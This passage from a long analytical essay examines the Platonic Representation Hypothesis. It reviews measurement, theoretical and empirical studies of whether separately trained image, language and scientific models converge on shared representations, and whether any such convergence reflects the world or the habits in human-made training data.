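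Koepke and colleagues use this result against the Aristotelian hypothesis. They argue that the "local" agreement that survives calibration is agreement about broad categories. Suppose, for example, that one picture in a hundred shows a dog. In a gallery of a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog are roughly all the other dogs, so two models will agree if they merely group dogs together. In a gallery of a million there are 10,000 dogs, and the ten nearest depend on breed, pose or background. Two models that agreed only about which pictures show dogs would then share about one neighbour in a thousand.

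Koepke and colleagues seem to be right on this point. Gröger and colleagues increased the number of neighbours from ten to a hundred in a gallery of 1,024. They tested coarser neighbourhoods than the original ones but no finer ones, so their result does not show that models converge on fine local structure.

Koepke and colleagues go further and suggest that the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap. This is less convincing because it doesn't explain why calibration removes most of the trend from CKA but almost none of it from the nearest-neighbour score.

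### Shared relations without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in two ways. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances once it has found the neighbours, whereas CKA is global and depends on the numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found.

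To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items without forming a loop. For $n$ items it has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common:

$$S(X,Y) = \frac{|T_X \cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

In the five-item example, the image network's tree and the language model's tree both link dog to wolf, horse to cart and cart to car. The fourth link joins horse to wolf in the image network's tree and horse to dog in the language model's. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75, even though the lengths of the links differ a good deal.

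You and colleagues then brought distances back in, a little at a time. They gave each shared link or shared neighbour a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D}_X(i,j) - \log \tilde{D}_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{D}_X(i,j)$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in model $X$, relative to that model's typical large distances. The parameter $\tau$ sets how strict the test is and is not the threshold used in calibration. If one model places two items twice as far apart as the other does, the weight is one half when $\tau$ is 1 and practically zero when $\tau$ is 0.01.

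After calibration, agreement about neighbours and about links in the tree generally rose with model capacity. As the test of distances became stricter, alignment weakened and the trend flattened for both neighbours and the tree. The same happened with video and text, and with a different distance measure, which adapts to the local spread of the data. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, even at the global scale, but much less on how far apart those items are.

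The first half of that conclusion needs some caution because a spanning tree is less global than it sounds. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Some of the rise in tree overlap may therefore reflect only agreement about nearest neighbours. The strictest test, at $\tau = 0.0001$, reduces the weight to almost nothing when two distances differ by 1 per cent. Separately trained models could hardly be expected to pass it, so the gradual flattening is more informative than the result at the extreme.

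Measurements by Koepke and colleagues give the distinction some independent support. Their version of RSA is global but uses only the order of the distances, not their size. Among 19 language models that Huh and colleagues used, scores on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in calibrated RSA, but only about 21 per cent of the variation in calibrated CKA. So a global measure can keep much of its trend after calibration if it ignores exact distances.

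### Do newer language models continue the trend?

The hypothesis predicts that alignment will keep growing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, made up of the 19 older ones and 36 more recent ones, using the original pictures, captions and ten neighbours. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line that predicts an older model's alignment with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. Then they checked how well the line predicted the alignment of the newer models:

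$$R^2_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the alignment of a newer model, $\hat{a}_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar{a}$ is the average alignment of the newer models. Perfect predictions give 1. A negative value means the line's predictions were worse than using the average for every model.

The line had some success with two tests close to what language models train on, with values of 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text and 0.30 for HellaSwag. The values for the other four were negative: −0.58 for ARC (science questions), −0.66 for MMLU (general knowledge), −1.41 for LogiQA2 (logic) and −1.75 for GSM8K (school mathematics). Models that beat the strongest older model on these tests were not more closely aligned with DINOv2. Recent models without the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant also failed to follow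 the line, so that training is not the only cause. For these models, even the values for Wikipedia text and HellaSwag were slightly negative.

The failure on ARC is more informative than the failure on GSM8K, because the line had accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the older models on ARC but only about a third on GSM8K. Huh and colleagues had also reported a sharply curved relation on GSM8K, so a straight line was unlikely to extrapolate well there. Koepke and colleagues used only four sizes of DINOv2 as image models, and they did not test whether alignment still rises when image and language models improve together.

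Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were responsible. They compared 21 language models, from older families such as BLOOMZ to recent ones such as Qwen, with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. On the original Wikipedia data, whose captions are short and often uninformative, the correlation between alignment and MMLU scores was 0.46. On CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, it was 0.26 and not statistically significant. On DOCCI, which has long, detailed descriptions written by people, it was 0.66 with or without calibration. Also on DOCCI, alignment had a correlation of 0.73 with ARC scores but no significant correlation with GSM8K scores. Herbst and colleagues suggest that alignment is related to knowledge about the world that pictures also contain, which mathematics tests such as GSM8K hardly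 measure.

Length does not seem to explain the difference. When a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation with MMLU was still 0.59. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions must be clean and visually informative for the trend to appear. This is plausible, but the datasets also contain different pictures, and only the length comparison used the same pictures throughout.

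The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Herbst and colleagues test whether stronger models are more aligned across a group that includes weak ones, while Koepke and colleagues test whether the strongest models continue the trend set by earlier ones. If alignment rises at first and then levels off, stronger models will be more aligned across the whole group, but the strongest won't continue the earlier trend.

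However, the work on captions reveals a weakness in the trend test. Koepke and colleagues object that Gröger and colleagues used the terse Wikipedia captions, which limit measurable alignment. They found that even two language models from different families had an RSA of only 0.75 on these captions, while language models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on Gemini's descriptions. But their own trend test also used the terse captions. Alignment may have levelled off because the newer models stopped converging, or because they had already used all the information in the captions. Repeating the extrapolation to newer models with richer descriptions would help distinguish these explanations. Even a positive result would show only coarse agreement, since Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items in their main tests.

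### When several captions fit one picture

All these comparisons match one picture with one caption, but many sentences can describe the same picture, and many pictures can fit the same sentence. Koepke and colleagues tested this many-to-many case with CycleReward, a dataset with eleven generated captions for each real picture and twelve generated pictures for each written prompt.

Adding pictures to each prompt lowered the score with ten neighbours from 0.119 to 0.012, and adding captions to each picture lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. The score showed a similar decline on Wikipedia, using captions paired with at least five different pictures and pictures paired with at least five different captions.

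The nearest-neighbour score falls as pictures are added because pictures made from the same prompt look alike and become one another's neighbours. The prompt has only one vector in the language model, so its neighbours there must come from other prompts. The two lists of neighbours then differ even if neither model has changed how it arranges anything. On the same vectors, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59, so the drop should not be read as evidence that the models disagree. Koepke and colleagues accordingly treat it as a flaw in the test. The drop does not count against Premise 1, but it does mean the score behind the original trend is a poor guide to how models compare on ordinary data, where one-to-one pairs are rare.

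### Coarse and fine agreement

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet pictures, which are sorted into a thousand labeled categories, to find out what the models do share. They had Gemini describe each picture at several lengths, from a sentence to more than a thousand words, and compared DINOv2 with twelve language models. They used the agreement between pairs of image models as a ceiling, reasoning that a language model should not be expected to match an image model better than another image model does.

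Agreement between images and text reached 83 to 92 per cent of this ceiling when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent with RSA. Agreement rose with description length until somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so short captions explain part of the gap but apparently not all of it.

The measures differ so much because they weight the structure of a representation differently. A representation can be divided into independent axes, ordered by how much the items vary along them. The first three axes carry about 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only these three axes for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA between them was 0.75. When they restored the others, it fell to 0.55. Restoring them hardly affected the agreement between two image models or between two language models, so the remaining axes are not just noise. Models of each kind seem to share a finer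 structure that the other kind lacks.

Image and language models seem to share more than three broad contrasts. Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors for the Wikipedia data in a similar way but measured agreement about neighbours instead. The agreement eventually collapsed as they compressed the vectors further, and they needed roughly 100 dimensions to preserve most of it. That is a small fraction of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but it is enough for many distinctions between kinds of things.

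The size of the agreement also depends on the data. On DOCCI and on COCO, a collection with short human-written captions, Herbst and colleagues found scores above 0.3 for the best pairs of separately trained image and language models. That is about twice the highest score Huh and colleagues reported, though well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same modality. These pairs also scored higher than the two halves of CLIP, which were trained together on images and captions. CLIP's training rewards placing an image near its own caption, which does not require the images to have the same neighbours as the captions.

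Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse structure but differ in fine structure. Their results from large galleries support this, but some of their ImageNet results fit it less well. When they compared pictures only with others in the same category, the agreement between images and text reached 77 to 85 per cent of the image models' ceiling, well above the 51 to 58 per cent for all pictures together, even though comparisons within a category should test finer structure. When they averaged each category into a single point, the RSA was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models.

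The models thus arrange categories in fairly similar ways, and also the pictures within a category. Agreement seems to be lowest when the test ranks distances between individual pictures from different categories. Some of those rankings may not matter much, such as whether a photograph of a dog is closer to one of a lorry or one of a chair. The figure of 51 to 58 per cent may therefore overstate how much fine content the models do not share. But agreement within a category need not reflect finer kinds of thing, because two photographs of dogs can also differ in background, lighting and camera angle, and Gemini's descriptions include all of these.

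### The version of Premise 1 that remains

The measurements support a narrower claim than Premise 1. Among the models that Huh and colleagues studied, stronger language models agree more with image models about which items in a varied collection are in the roughly 1 per cent nearest to a given item. The measurements do not show that models converge on the distances between items, or on the closest matches in a very large collection. It is unsettled whether the newest language models are still converging with image models even on this coarse measure.

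This narrower premise could help settle broad contents, such as whether a state represents dogs or lorries, but it offers little help in choosing between *dog* and *dog or dog-like fox*. Two models can agree on the nearest 1 per cent of a mixed collection and still disagree about where the foxes belong, or both can put them among the dogs. The agreement within ImageNet categories means that models may share some finer distinctions, but Koepke and colleagues found that stronger language models did not bring fine-grained alignment. Many of the rival contents in Fodor's disjunction problem differ in such fine ways, so even if the other two premises were true, the argument from convergence would at best separate broad alternatives and leave many of the closer ones open.

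## Why would separately trained models converge at all?

Ordinary training does not reward a network for resembling another, so even the coarse agreement between image and language models needs an explanation. One explanation, given in Premise 2, is that the models track the same properties of the world. Huh and colleagues support a similar claim by describing three pressures that could make models converge and proving that, in a simplified world, certain learners must end up with the same kernel.

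### Three pressures on training

According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Suppose a network has a single unit that places a dog, a wolf, a horse, a cart and a car on a line, in one of 120 possible orders. If the first task is to separate the animals from the vehicles with one cut, 24 orders remain. If a second task is to separate the things people ride (horse, cart and car) from the dog and the wolf with another cut, the horse has to be in the middle, and only 8 orders remain. Two networks that can do both tasks are therefore more likely to agree on the order than two that can do only the first.

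Huh and colleagues credit this idea to Cao and Yamins, who in 2024 called it the contravariance principle. Under this principle, a hard goal has fewer solutions than an easy one. The principle is slightly more general, since one hard task can narrow the options as much as many easy ones. Predicting the next word in every kind of text may be such a task.

Tasks restrict some features of a representation more than others. In the example, they restrict the order of the items but not the gaps between them, so the horse can be anywhere between the wolf and the cart. This would fit the finding of You and colleagues that models agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are. The direct evidence for the hypothesis is weaker. Image models that solved more tasks agreed more closely, but this is only a correlation, and those models also differed in their training images.

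The capacity hypothesis is that larger networks converge more. If an objective has one best representation, two large networks can both get close to it, while two small ones may reach different approximations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) reports this pattern in networks trained to match the upper and lower parts of small photographs. As the number of hidden units increased from 64 to 8,192, the representations of separately trained networks came closer to being linear transformations of one another. More training data had the same effect. The representations always had 64 dimensions, so longer vectors do not explain the increased similarity. But the networks in each pair shared their data and objective. The capacity hypothesis applies to an image model and a language model only if their different objectives have similar optima, which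 is much less obvious.

Models of the same design may also be similar for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their shared transformer architecture. CKA scores are hard to compare without calibration, and in the stitching experiments an untrained network could not replace a trained one. Still, the result supports Ramidi and Scharp's (2026) suspicion of the platonic conclusion. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, they accept that separately trained models share a structure, but argue that it could come from the algorithms that produce the embeddings.

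The simplicity bias hypothesis addresses a gap in the other two. Networks that give the same outputs can still differ internally, and a network with a billion parameters could detect dogs in a needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks prefer simple solutions, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Part of this preference comes from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and part arises without any penalty. But the studies they cite for this preference concern the function a network computes, and two networks can compute the same simple function with different distances between items in their hidden layers.

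The three pressures would make models converge on whatever regularities the tasks and data contain, whether or not they reflect the world. Huh and colleagues connect the pressures to reality by arguing that, with enough data, a model that does well on its training set also does well on the process that generated the data. For a model trained on the web, however, that process includes people deciding what to photograph, describe and upload. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the items used for the comparison as well as on the model, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment alone.

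### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The formal result of Huh and colleagues concerns contrastive learners and has four assumptions.

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events.
2. Each modality observes events one-to-one: every event produces exactly one observation, and no two events produce the same one.
3. Two observations form a positive pair if they occur close together in time. In a negative pair, the two observations come from independently chosen times.
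4. The learner gives each observation $x$ a vector $f(x)$ and uses the inner product of two vectors to estimate the log odds that the pair is positive.

Let $P_{\text{co}}(a,b)$ be the probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ as a positive pair, and let $p$ be the share of positive pairs in training. A negative pair contains $a$ and $b$ with probability $P(a)P(b)$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair is positive are

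$$\frac{p\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the factor $p/(1-p)$ into a constant $c$, so the best possible learner satisfies

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero if equally often, and negative if less often. Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products, but Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if each event is likely enough to recur within a short time.

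The last step depends on the one-to-one assumption. If every event has one photograph and one sentence of its own, photographs and sentences are two sets of names for the same events. Renaming events does not change how often they occur together. The PMI of two photographs therefore equals the PMI of the matching sentences, so the image learner and the text learner learn the same kernel, apart from the constant.

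An invented example illustrates this with four events: seeing a crane (the bird), a lake, a crane (the machine) and a building site. The table gives the probability of each pair in units of 1/32.

| | Bird | Lake | Machine | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lake | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Site | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 8, so each event has a probability of 1/4, and by chance every pair would have a probability of 1/16, or 2/32. With logarithms to base 2, entries of 4, 2 and 1 have a PMI of 1, 0 and −1. If the constant $c$ is 1, the inner products are 2, 1 and 0. Four vectors of equal length can produce these values. The bird vector is at 60 degrees to the lake vector, the machine vector is at 60 degrees to the site vector, and the two pairs are at right angles to each other. An image learner with one photograph per event and a text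 learner with one word per event would both find this arrangement.

But English uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine. A learner that sees only words must merge the two rows and the two columns. The word "crane" then has a probability of 1/2. It occurs with "lake" three times in thirty-two, compared with the four expected by chance, so their PMI is $\log_2(3/4)$, or −0.42.

| Pair | PMI in pictures | PMI in words |
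|---|---|---|
| bird and lake | 0 | −0.42 |
| machine and lake | −1 | −0.42 |
| bird and site | −1 | −0.42 |
| machine and site | 0 | −0.42 |
| bird and machine | −1 | 0.32 |
| lake and site | −1 | −1 |

The two kernels no longer match, and no constant can fix this, because the last row already agrees while the others do not. The bird is nearer to the lake than to the site in pictures, but the word "crane" is equally near to both. More training data would only make the estimate of this difference more precise.

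A real language model can often tell from the rest of the sentence which crane is meant, so this example exaggerates the effect of a single ambiguous word. But real captions do not match pictures one-to-one either, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for observations that do.

### What counts as an event

The proof uses only how often the four events occur together. Suppose the events are instead four kinds of picture that people post on a website, and the table records which kinds they post on the same day. The calculation is unchanged, but the kernel now reflects posting habits. Huh and colleagues accept events that only index observations. They suggest in a footnote that this interpretation may be closer to Plato's intent, and that the joint distribution of these indices could itself be the platonic reality. Under that interpretation, the world-tracking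 and data-statistics readings no longer compete, so the theorem can't be evidence for one against the other.

Co-occurrence is also different from likeness. The crane's vector is close to the lake's because cranes and lakes occur together, although they have little else in common. The vectors for two bird species that live on different continents would be far apart. So even if the events are physical, the theorem shows only that the models share a record of which things occur together. To conclude that the models represent something as a bird, one would have to show that things of the same kind also tend to occur together.

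The result also depends on the training objective. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note that the idealised learners agree on all distances, which is far more than the overlap of neighbours that Huh and colleagues measured. For a finite model of contrastive learning, they prove that learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of distances when samples are large, but not on the distances themselves. For example, one learner's inner products might equal the PMI, and another's might equal the ratio inside the logarithm. In the crane example, the squared distance from the bird is 2 to the lake and 4 to the machine for the first learner, but 2 and 3 for the second. This offers another explanation for why models share relations more than distances. It may not apply to ordinary networks, though, because Shi and colleagues also found that several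 of the theorems' predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

### When does training recover hidden causes?

Other mathematical results concern identifiability, or whether the data allow only one solution. For neural networks, the solution is usually unique only up to a simple transformation, such as a rotation. It matters whether such a theorem shows that two models must match each other or that they must match the causes of their data.

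Roeder and colleagues prove that models must match each other. Their theorem covers models that compute the probability of an answer $y$ for an input $x$ from the inner product of two vectors, $f(x)$ and $g(y)$. This family includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2, where $x$ is the preceding text and $y$ is the next word. Suppose two such models, one marked with a prime and the other with a star, assign the same probabilities to every answer. Then they also assign the same ratio of probabilities to any two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, and taking logarithms gives

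$$(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B))^{\top} f'(x) = (g^*(y_A) - g^*(y_B))^{\top} f^*(x)$$

Each pair of answers gives one such equation. If the answers vary enough to give as many independent equations as $f$ has dimensions, solving them for $f'(x)$ gives $f'(x) = A f^*(x)$, where $A$ is a fixed invertible matrix.

In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more similar across models than three earlier layers, as we would expect from the theorem. But the matrix $A$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances and nearest neighbours need not be the same in the two models. The theorem also applies only to models that predict the same answers from the same inputs, which an image model and a language model do not. Nor does the match depend on the training data being true of the world, since models that had perfectly learned the statistics of a work of fiction would match each other just as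 well.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, connect the learned representation to the causes of the data. They assume that each observation comes from a set of hidden causes, such as the position of an object and the colour of the light, and that different causes always produce different observations. Each combination of causes is a point on a sphere, all points are equally likely, and positive pairs come from nearby points according to a particular bell-shaped distribution. They show that, with unlimited negative examples, a contrastive learner does best when the pattern of closeness in its representation matches that distribution. The representation must then preserve the inner products between the hidden causes, so it can differ from them only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a change of scale.

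The experiments used ten hidden causes and a random network that turned them into observations. A linear function of the learned representation accounted for 99.4 per cent of the variation in the true causes. The figure stayed between about 98 and 99.9 per cent when the experiments broke the assumptions about how likely different points were and how positive pairs arose. It dropped sharply only when the causes became more concentrated than the positive pairs, so that related and unrelated observations looked much the same. Recovering each cause separately was harder and failed in some settings.

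These experiments are the best mathematical support for the world-tracking reading, because they compare a representation with known causes and not just with another representation. If two modalities met the assumptions and had the same hidden causes, their representations would also have to agree with each other. This is difficult to apply to real data. Nobody knows the true causes of ordinary photographs, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested artificial scenes and the outlines of pedestrians in videos instead. A caption also has causes that a photograph lacks, such as the writer's vocabulary and interests, and it does not reveal the exact angle of the light in the photograph.

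Balestriero and LeCun (2026) extend the argument to separately trained models of any number of modalities in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give related inputs, called positive pairs, similar vectors, while a second part of its loss prevents it from giving all inputs the same vector. The proof again treats a one-to-one observation as a new label for a state of the world. If the positive pairs of images and of texts link the same states in the same proportions, both networks solve the same problem with the states labelled differently. If that problem has only one solution up to a rotation, the two networks' solutions differ by at most a rotation.

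Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to this last condition. Balestriero and LeCun describe good positive pairs as two observations of one scene. In a one-to-one world, both observations come from the same state, so the network can give them the same vector whatever that vector is. The loss therefore does not restrict how different states are arranged. With three equally likely states and one unit, for example, one network may put the third state halfway between the other two, while another puts the first two at the same point and the third far away. Both satisfy the loss perfectly, and no rotation turns one arrangement into the other.

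The objection holds for pairs of that kind. However, the theorem also allows pairs that link different states, such as successive moments in a video, and for those the solution can be unique. Li grants this but replies that the experiments do not establish it and that captions violate the one-to-one assumption anyway, as Balestriero and LeCun admit. The shared structure therefore comes from the links between different states. In the crane example, the bird's representation is near the lake's only because the two occur together.

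In experiments that the theorem does not cover, Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model with 109 million parameters on texts about 940 million web images, using texts about the same image as positive pairs. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures that Huh and colleagues had used, the model's nearest-neighbour score with DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. On the same texts, training on pairs needed 21.6 million samples to reach the alignment that next-word prediction reached with 900 million. So alignment does not depend only on size, and it may depend more on which inputs a model learns to treat as related. However, the images determined which texts were paired, so this text model was less independent of vision than an ordinary language model.

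### A proof for deep linear networks

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) starts from the training method. It explains in detail a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no non-linear function in between. Two such networks may differ in depth and width. Both learn to predict the same targets from the same items, but each receives the items through its own invertible linear transformation, which stands in for a modality.

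Most of the best solutions for these networks do not align, because one layer can stretch the distances between items and the next can undo the stretch. The theorem depends on how training chooses among these equally accurate solutions. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights in steps of finite size using small random batches of data, and this has roughly the same effect as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell\|^2$$

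where $\ell$ is the loss on one item, $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. The second term favours solutions with small gradients.

Suppose a network has two layers of one unit each, and its two weights must multiply to 6. The second term is then proportional to the sum of their squares, which is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12 when both are $\sqrt{6}$, so training pushes the weights toward the balanced solution. Ziyin and Chuang show that in larger networks, a similar balance between neighbouring layers fixes each hidden representation up to rotation and scale, and the transformation that represents the modality cancels out. Every hidden layer of one network then aligns perfectly with every hidden layer of the other.

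They also list conditions that destroy the perfect match:

- Weight decay makes the hidden layers depend on the modality again.
- Infinitely small training steps remove the preference for balance, so the result depends on the starting weights.
- A network may stop at a solution that is not the best one, or the balanced solution may require a loss surface too steep for training to reach.
- The two networks may have differently transformed targets.
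- Each network's data may contain features that the other's lacks.

The last two matter most for images and text. A language model predicts words and an image model such as DINOv2 does not, and photographs and captions each contain information the other lacks. Weight decay also fits poorly with the simplicity bias hypothesis. Huh and colleagues name it as one source of the bias that should make networks converge, but in this model it keeps them apart.

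Ziyin and Chuang conclude that their mechanism matches none of the three proposed pressures, because all the competing solutions compute the same function and so are equally capable and simple. That is true of the function, but a preference for small gradients could still count as a bias towards simpler internal workings. Either way, the training method explains only why both networks arrive at the same arrangement. The arrangement itself depends on the statistics of the items and on the targets, which the theorem assumes are the same for both networks. The networks would share the arrangement just as perfectly if those statistics came from the habits of photographers and caption writers.

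## Is the shared structure that of the world or that of the training data?

According to Premise 2 of the argument from convergence, the world is the common cause of the structure that image and language models share. Both kinds of model arrange dogs, wolves and lorries in partly similar ways, and such a match is unlikely to be due to chance, so something must have shaped both.

The strength of the inference depends on how independent the models are. Suppose two students hand in identical exam answers. They probably both know the subject if they studied in different towns, but one may have copied from the other if they sat side by side. Identical correct answers do little to distinguish these explanations, because we would expect them in either case. A rare mistake that both students make, such as the same wrong date for a battle, is much stronger evidence of copying.

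Bayes' theorem makes the point exact. Let $A$ be the agreement between the models, $W$ the hypothesis that they follow the world, and $D$ the hypothesis that they follow the habits of the people who made their data. Then

$$\frac{P(W \mid A)}{P(D \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid W)}{P(A \mid D)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(D)}$$

If $W$ and $D$ both make agreement 90 per cent likely, the first factor on the right is 1, so the agreement is evidence against chance but doesn't change the odds between $W$ and $D$. To shift those odds, researchers need a case in which the world and the data would produce different structures. If the structure then follows the world, and this had a probability of 0.8 under $W$ and 0.1 under $D$, the odds in favour of $W$ rise eightfold.

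### The comparison with science

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, a view that the philosopher of science Larry Laudan criticised in 1981. He argued that success is a poor sign of truth, since the central terms of many successful theories referred to nothing. Nineteenth-century physicists explained the behaviour of light by an ether that filled all space, and earlier chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Both theories accounted for many observations and were widely accepted, but neither ether nor phlogiston exists.

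Some realists reply that part of these theories survived. Augustin Fresnel worked out his equations for reflected light when physicists believed in the ether, and optics still uses them. Science may therefore converge on the relations among things while being wrong about what the things are. Applied to neural networks, this reply would support the claim that models share a structure with the world, but not the claim that a particular state represents dogs.

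Agreement among models also arises differently from agreement among scientists. When two theories fit all the existing data, scientists can design an experiment to distinguish them. The image and language models in these studies could not gather new data this way and learned from whatever people had already chosen to record.

### How the rival causes could be separated

The world-tracking and data-statistics readings can both be true, because the world causes most of the statistics. Anders Søgaard, whom Ramidi and Scharp quote, points out that words such as "mountain" and "trail" occur together because people come across mountains and trails together. The two readings differ only where the training data is selective or mistaken. Newspapers, for example, report plane crashes far more often than safe landings, so a model that followed their statistics would link planes with crashes more closely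 than the actual frequency of crashes warrants.

Shared design and shared training objectives could also cause the shared structure. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one factor and keep the others fixed.

| Proposed common cause | What to change | Expected result if the proposal is right |
|---|---|---|
| The world | How people record or select data about the same things | The structure stays largely the same |
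| Habits in human-made data | The habits, such as what people photograph or write about together | The structure changes with the habits |
| Shared design or objective | The design or objective, with the data fixed | The structure changes although the data have not |

No model can learn a property that leaves no trace in any data, so the claim that the shared structure is that of the world can apply only to properties that do leave a trace.

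Studies conflict on how the training objective affects the match between image and language models. Luo and colleagues, in a study that Ramidi and Scharp review, found that image models trained without labels matched the arrangement of word vectors better than models trained with labels. Li and colleagues had found the opposite when they rotated image vectors onto the vectors of language models. The two studies used different models and measures, so it is unclear how much of the match comes from human labels.

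### Molecules and materials

Scientific models offer a better test in one respect, because nobody chooses how atoms behave. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input and predict their energy and the forces between them. Others take strings of characters that encode a molecule's bonds, and a few are ordinary language models.

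Edamadaka and colleagues found that the representations of models that read strings aligned with those of models that take atomic positions, although the two kinds of input look nothing alike. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best-performing model. The researchers suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

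Edamadaka and colleagues note that the small molecules in this test were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds convey most of the information that the positions do. The agreement between strings and positions is therefore less surprising, because the comparison was close to the one-to-one case in which Huh and colleagues' theorem predicts a match.

On materials similar to those in training, the models' similarity depended more on their training data than on their design. For example, an eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was more similar to a model of a different design, EquiformerV2, trained on the same dataset than to another eSEN model trained on different data. On molecules very unlike the training materials, models grouped by design instead. If the world were the main cause of the similarity, we would expect neither grouping, since all the models were representing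 the same atoms.

However, training datasets may differ in how much of the world they cover rather than in the human habits they reflect. For example, one may include atoms that are far from their resting positions while another does not. If coverage explains the difference, models trained on narrow data would come to agree as their data became broader. Edamadaka and colleagues take this view and call for more diverse training data.

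A more serious problem is that the models of materials learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method for solving the equations of quantum mechanics, and not from laboratory measurements. Their performance was also tested against calculated energies, so a model that reproduced the method's errors would score better than one that gave the true values. Matching the calculations brings the models closer to the world where the approximation is good, but where it is poor they would converge on its errors, and the alignment scores would look the same.

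Training methods also affected alignment. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and some models are designed to guarantee that their predictions respect this symmetry. One version of the model Orb V3 lacked this guarantee but was trained with a penalty for breaking the symmetry, and it aligned strongly with the models that have the guarantee. A version trained without the penalty aligned only weakly with them, although the two versions also compute forces differently. The symmetry is a real feature of the world, but researchers who already knew about it added it to the training. Models that share a true structure may therefore not have found it independently in their data.

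### The same galaxies through different instruments

Astronomers can record one galaxy with several instruments and measure its physical properties separately. This gives them an outside standard that captions and photographs lack. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used this to test eleven families of models, most of them trained on everyday images, video or text rather than pictures of galaxies.

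The researchers fitted linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The probes estimated three properties of 45,000 galaxies: mass, rate of star formation relative to mass, and redshift. Astronomers use redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands, to judge distance. Larger models generally gave better estimates, with rank correlations of 0.51 for pictures from the James Webb Space Telescope and 0.59 for pictures from a camera on the ground.

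Models that allowed better estimates also showed more agreement about nearest neighbours across instruments. This held between the two sets of pictures and between pictures and spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. To test whether the physical properties contributed to the agreement, Borrell and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the vectors. Agreement fell in all 21 pairs of models they tried, while removing random directions did not reduce it. They conclude that the models converge because of the underlying astrophysics.

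This is some of the best evidence for the world-tracking reading from real data, but one family of models went against the trend. In DINOv3, smaller models are trained to imitate a large one. The larger these smaller models were, the more they resembled the model they imitated and the less they resembled the other models, even though they represented the physical properties at least as well. Agreement rose with size in 51 of 69 comparisons among the other families, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3. Borrell and colleagues then left DINOv3 out of the tests that linked agreement to physical properties, so those results exclude the clearest exception to the trend.

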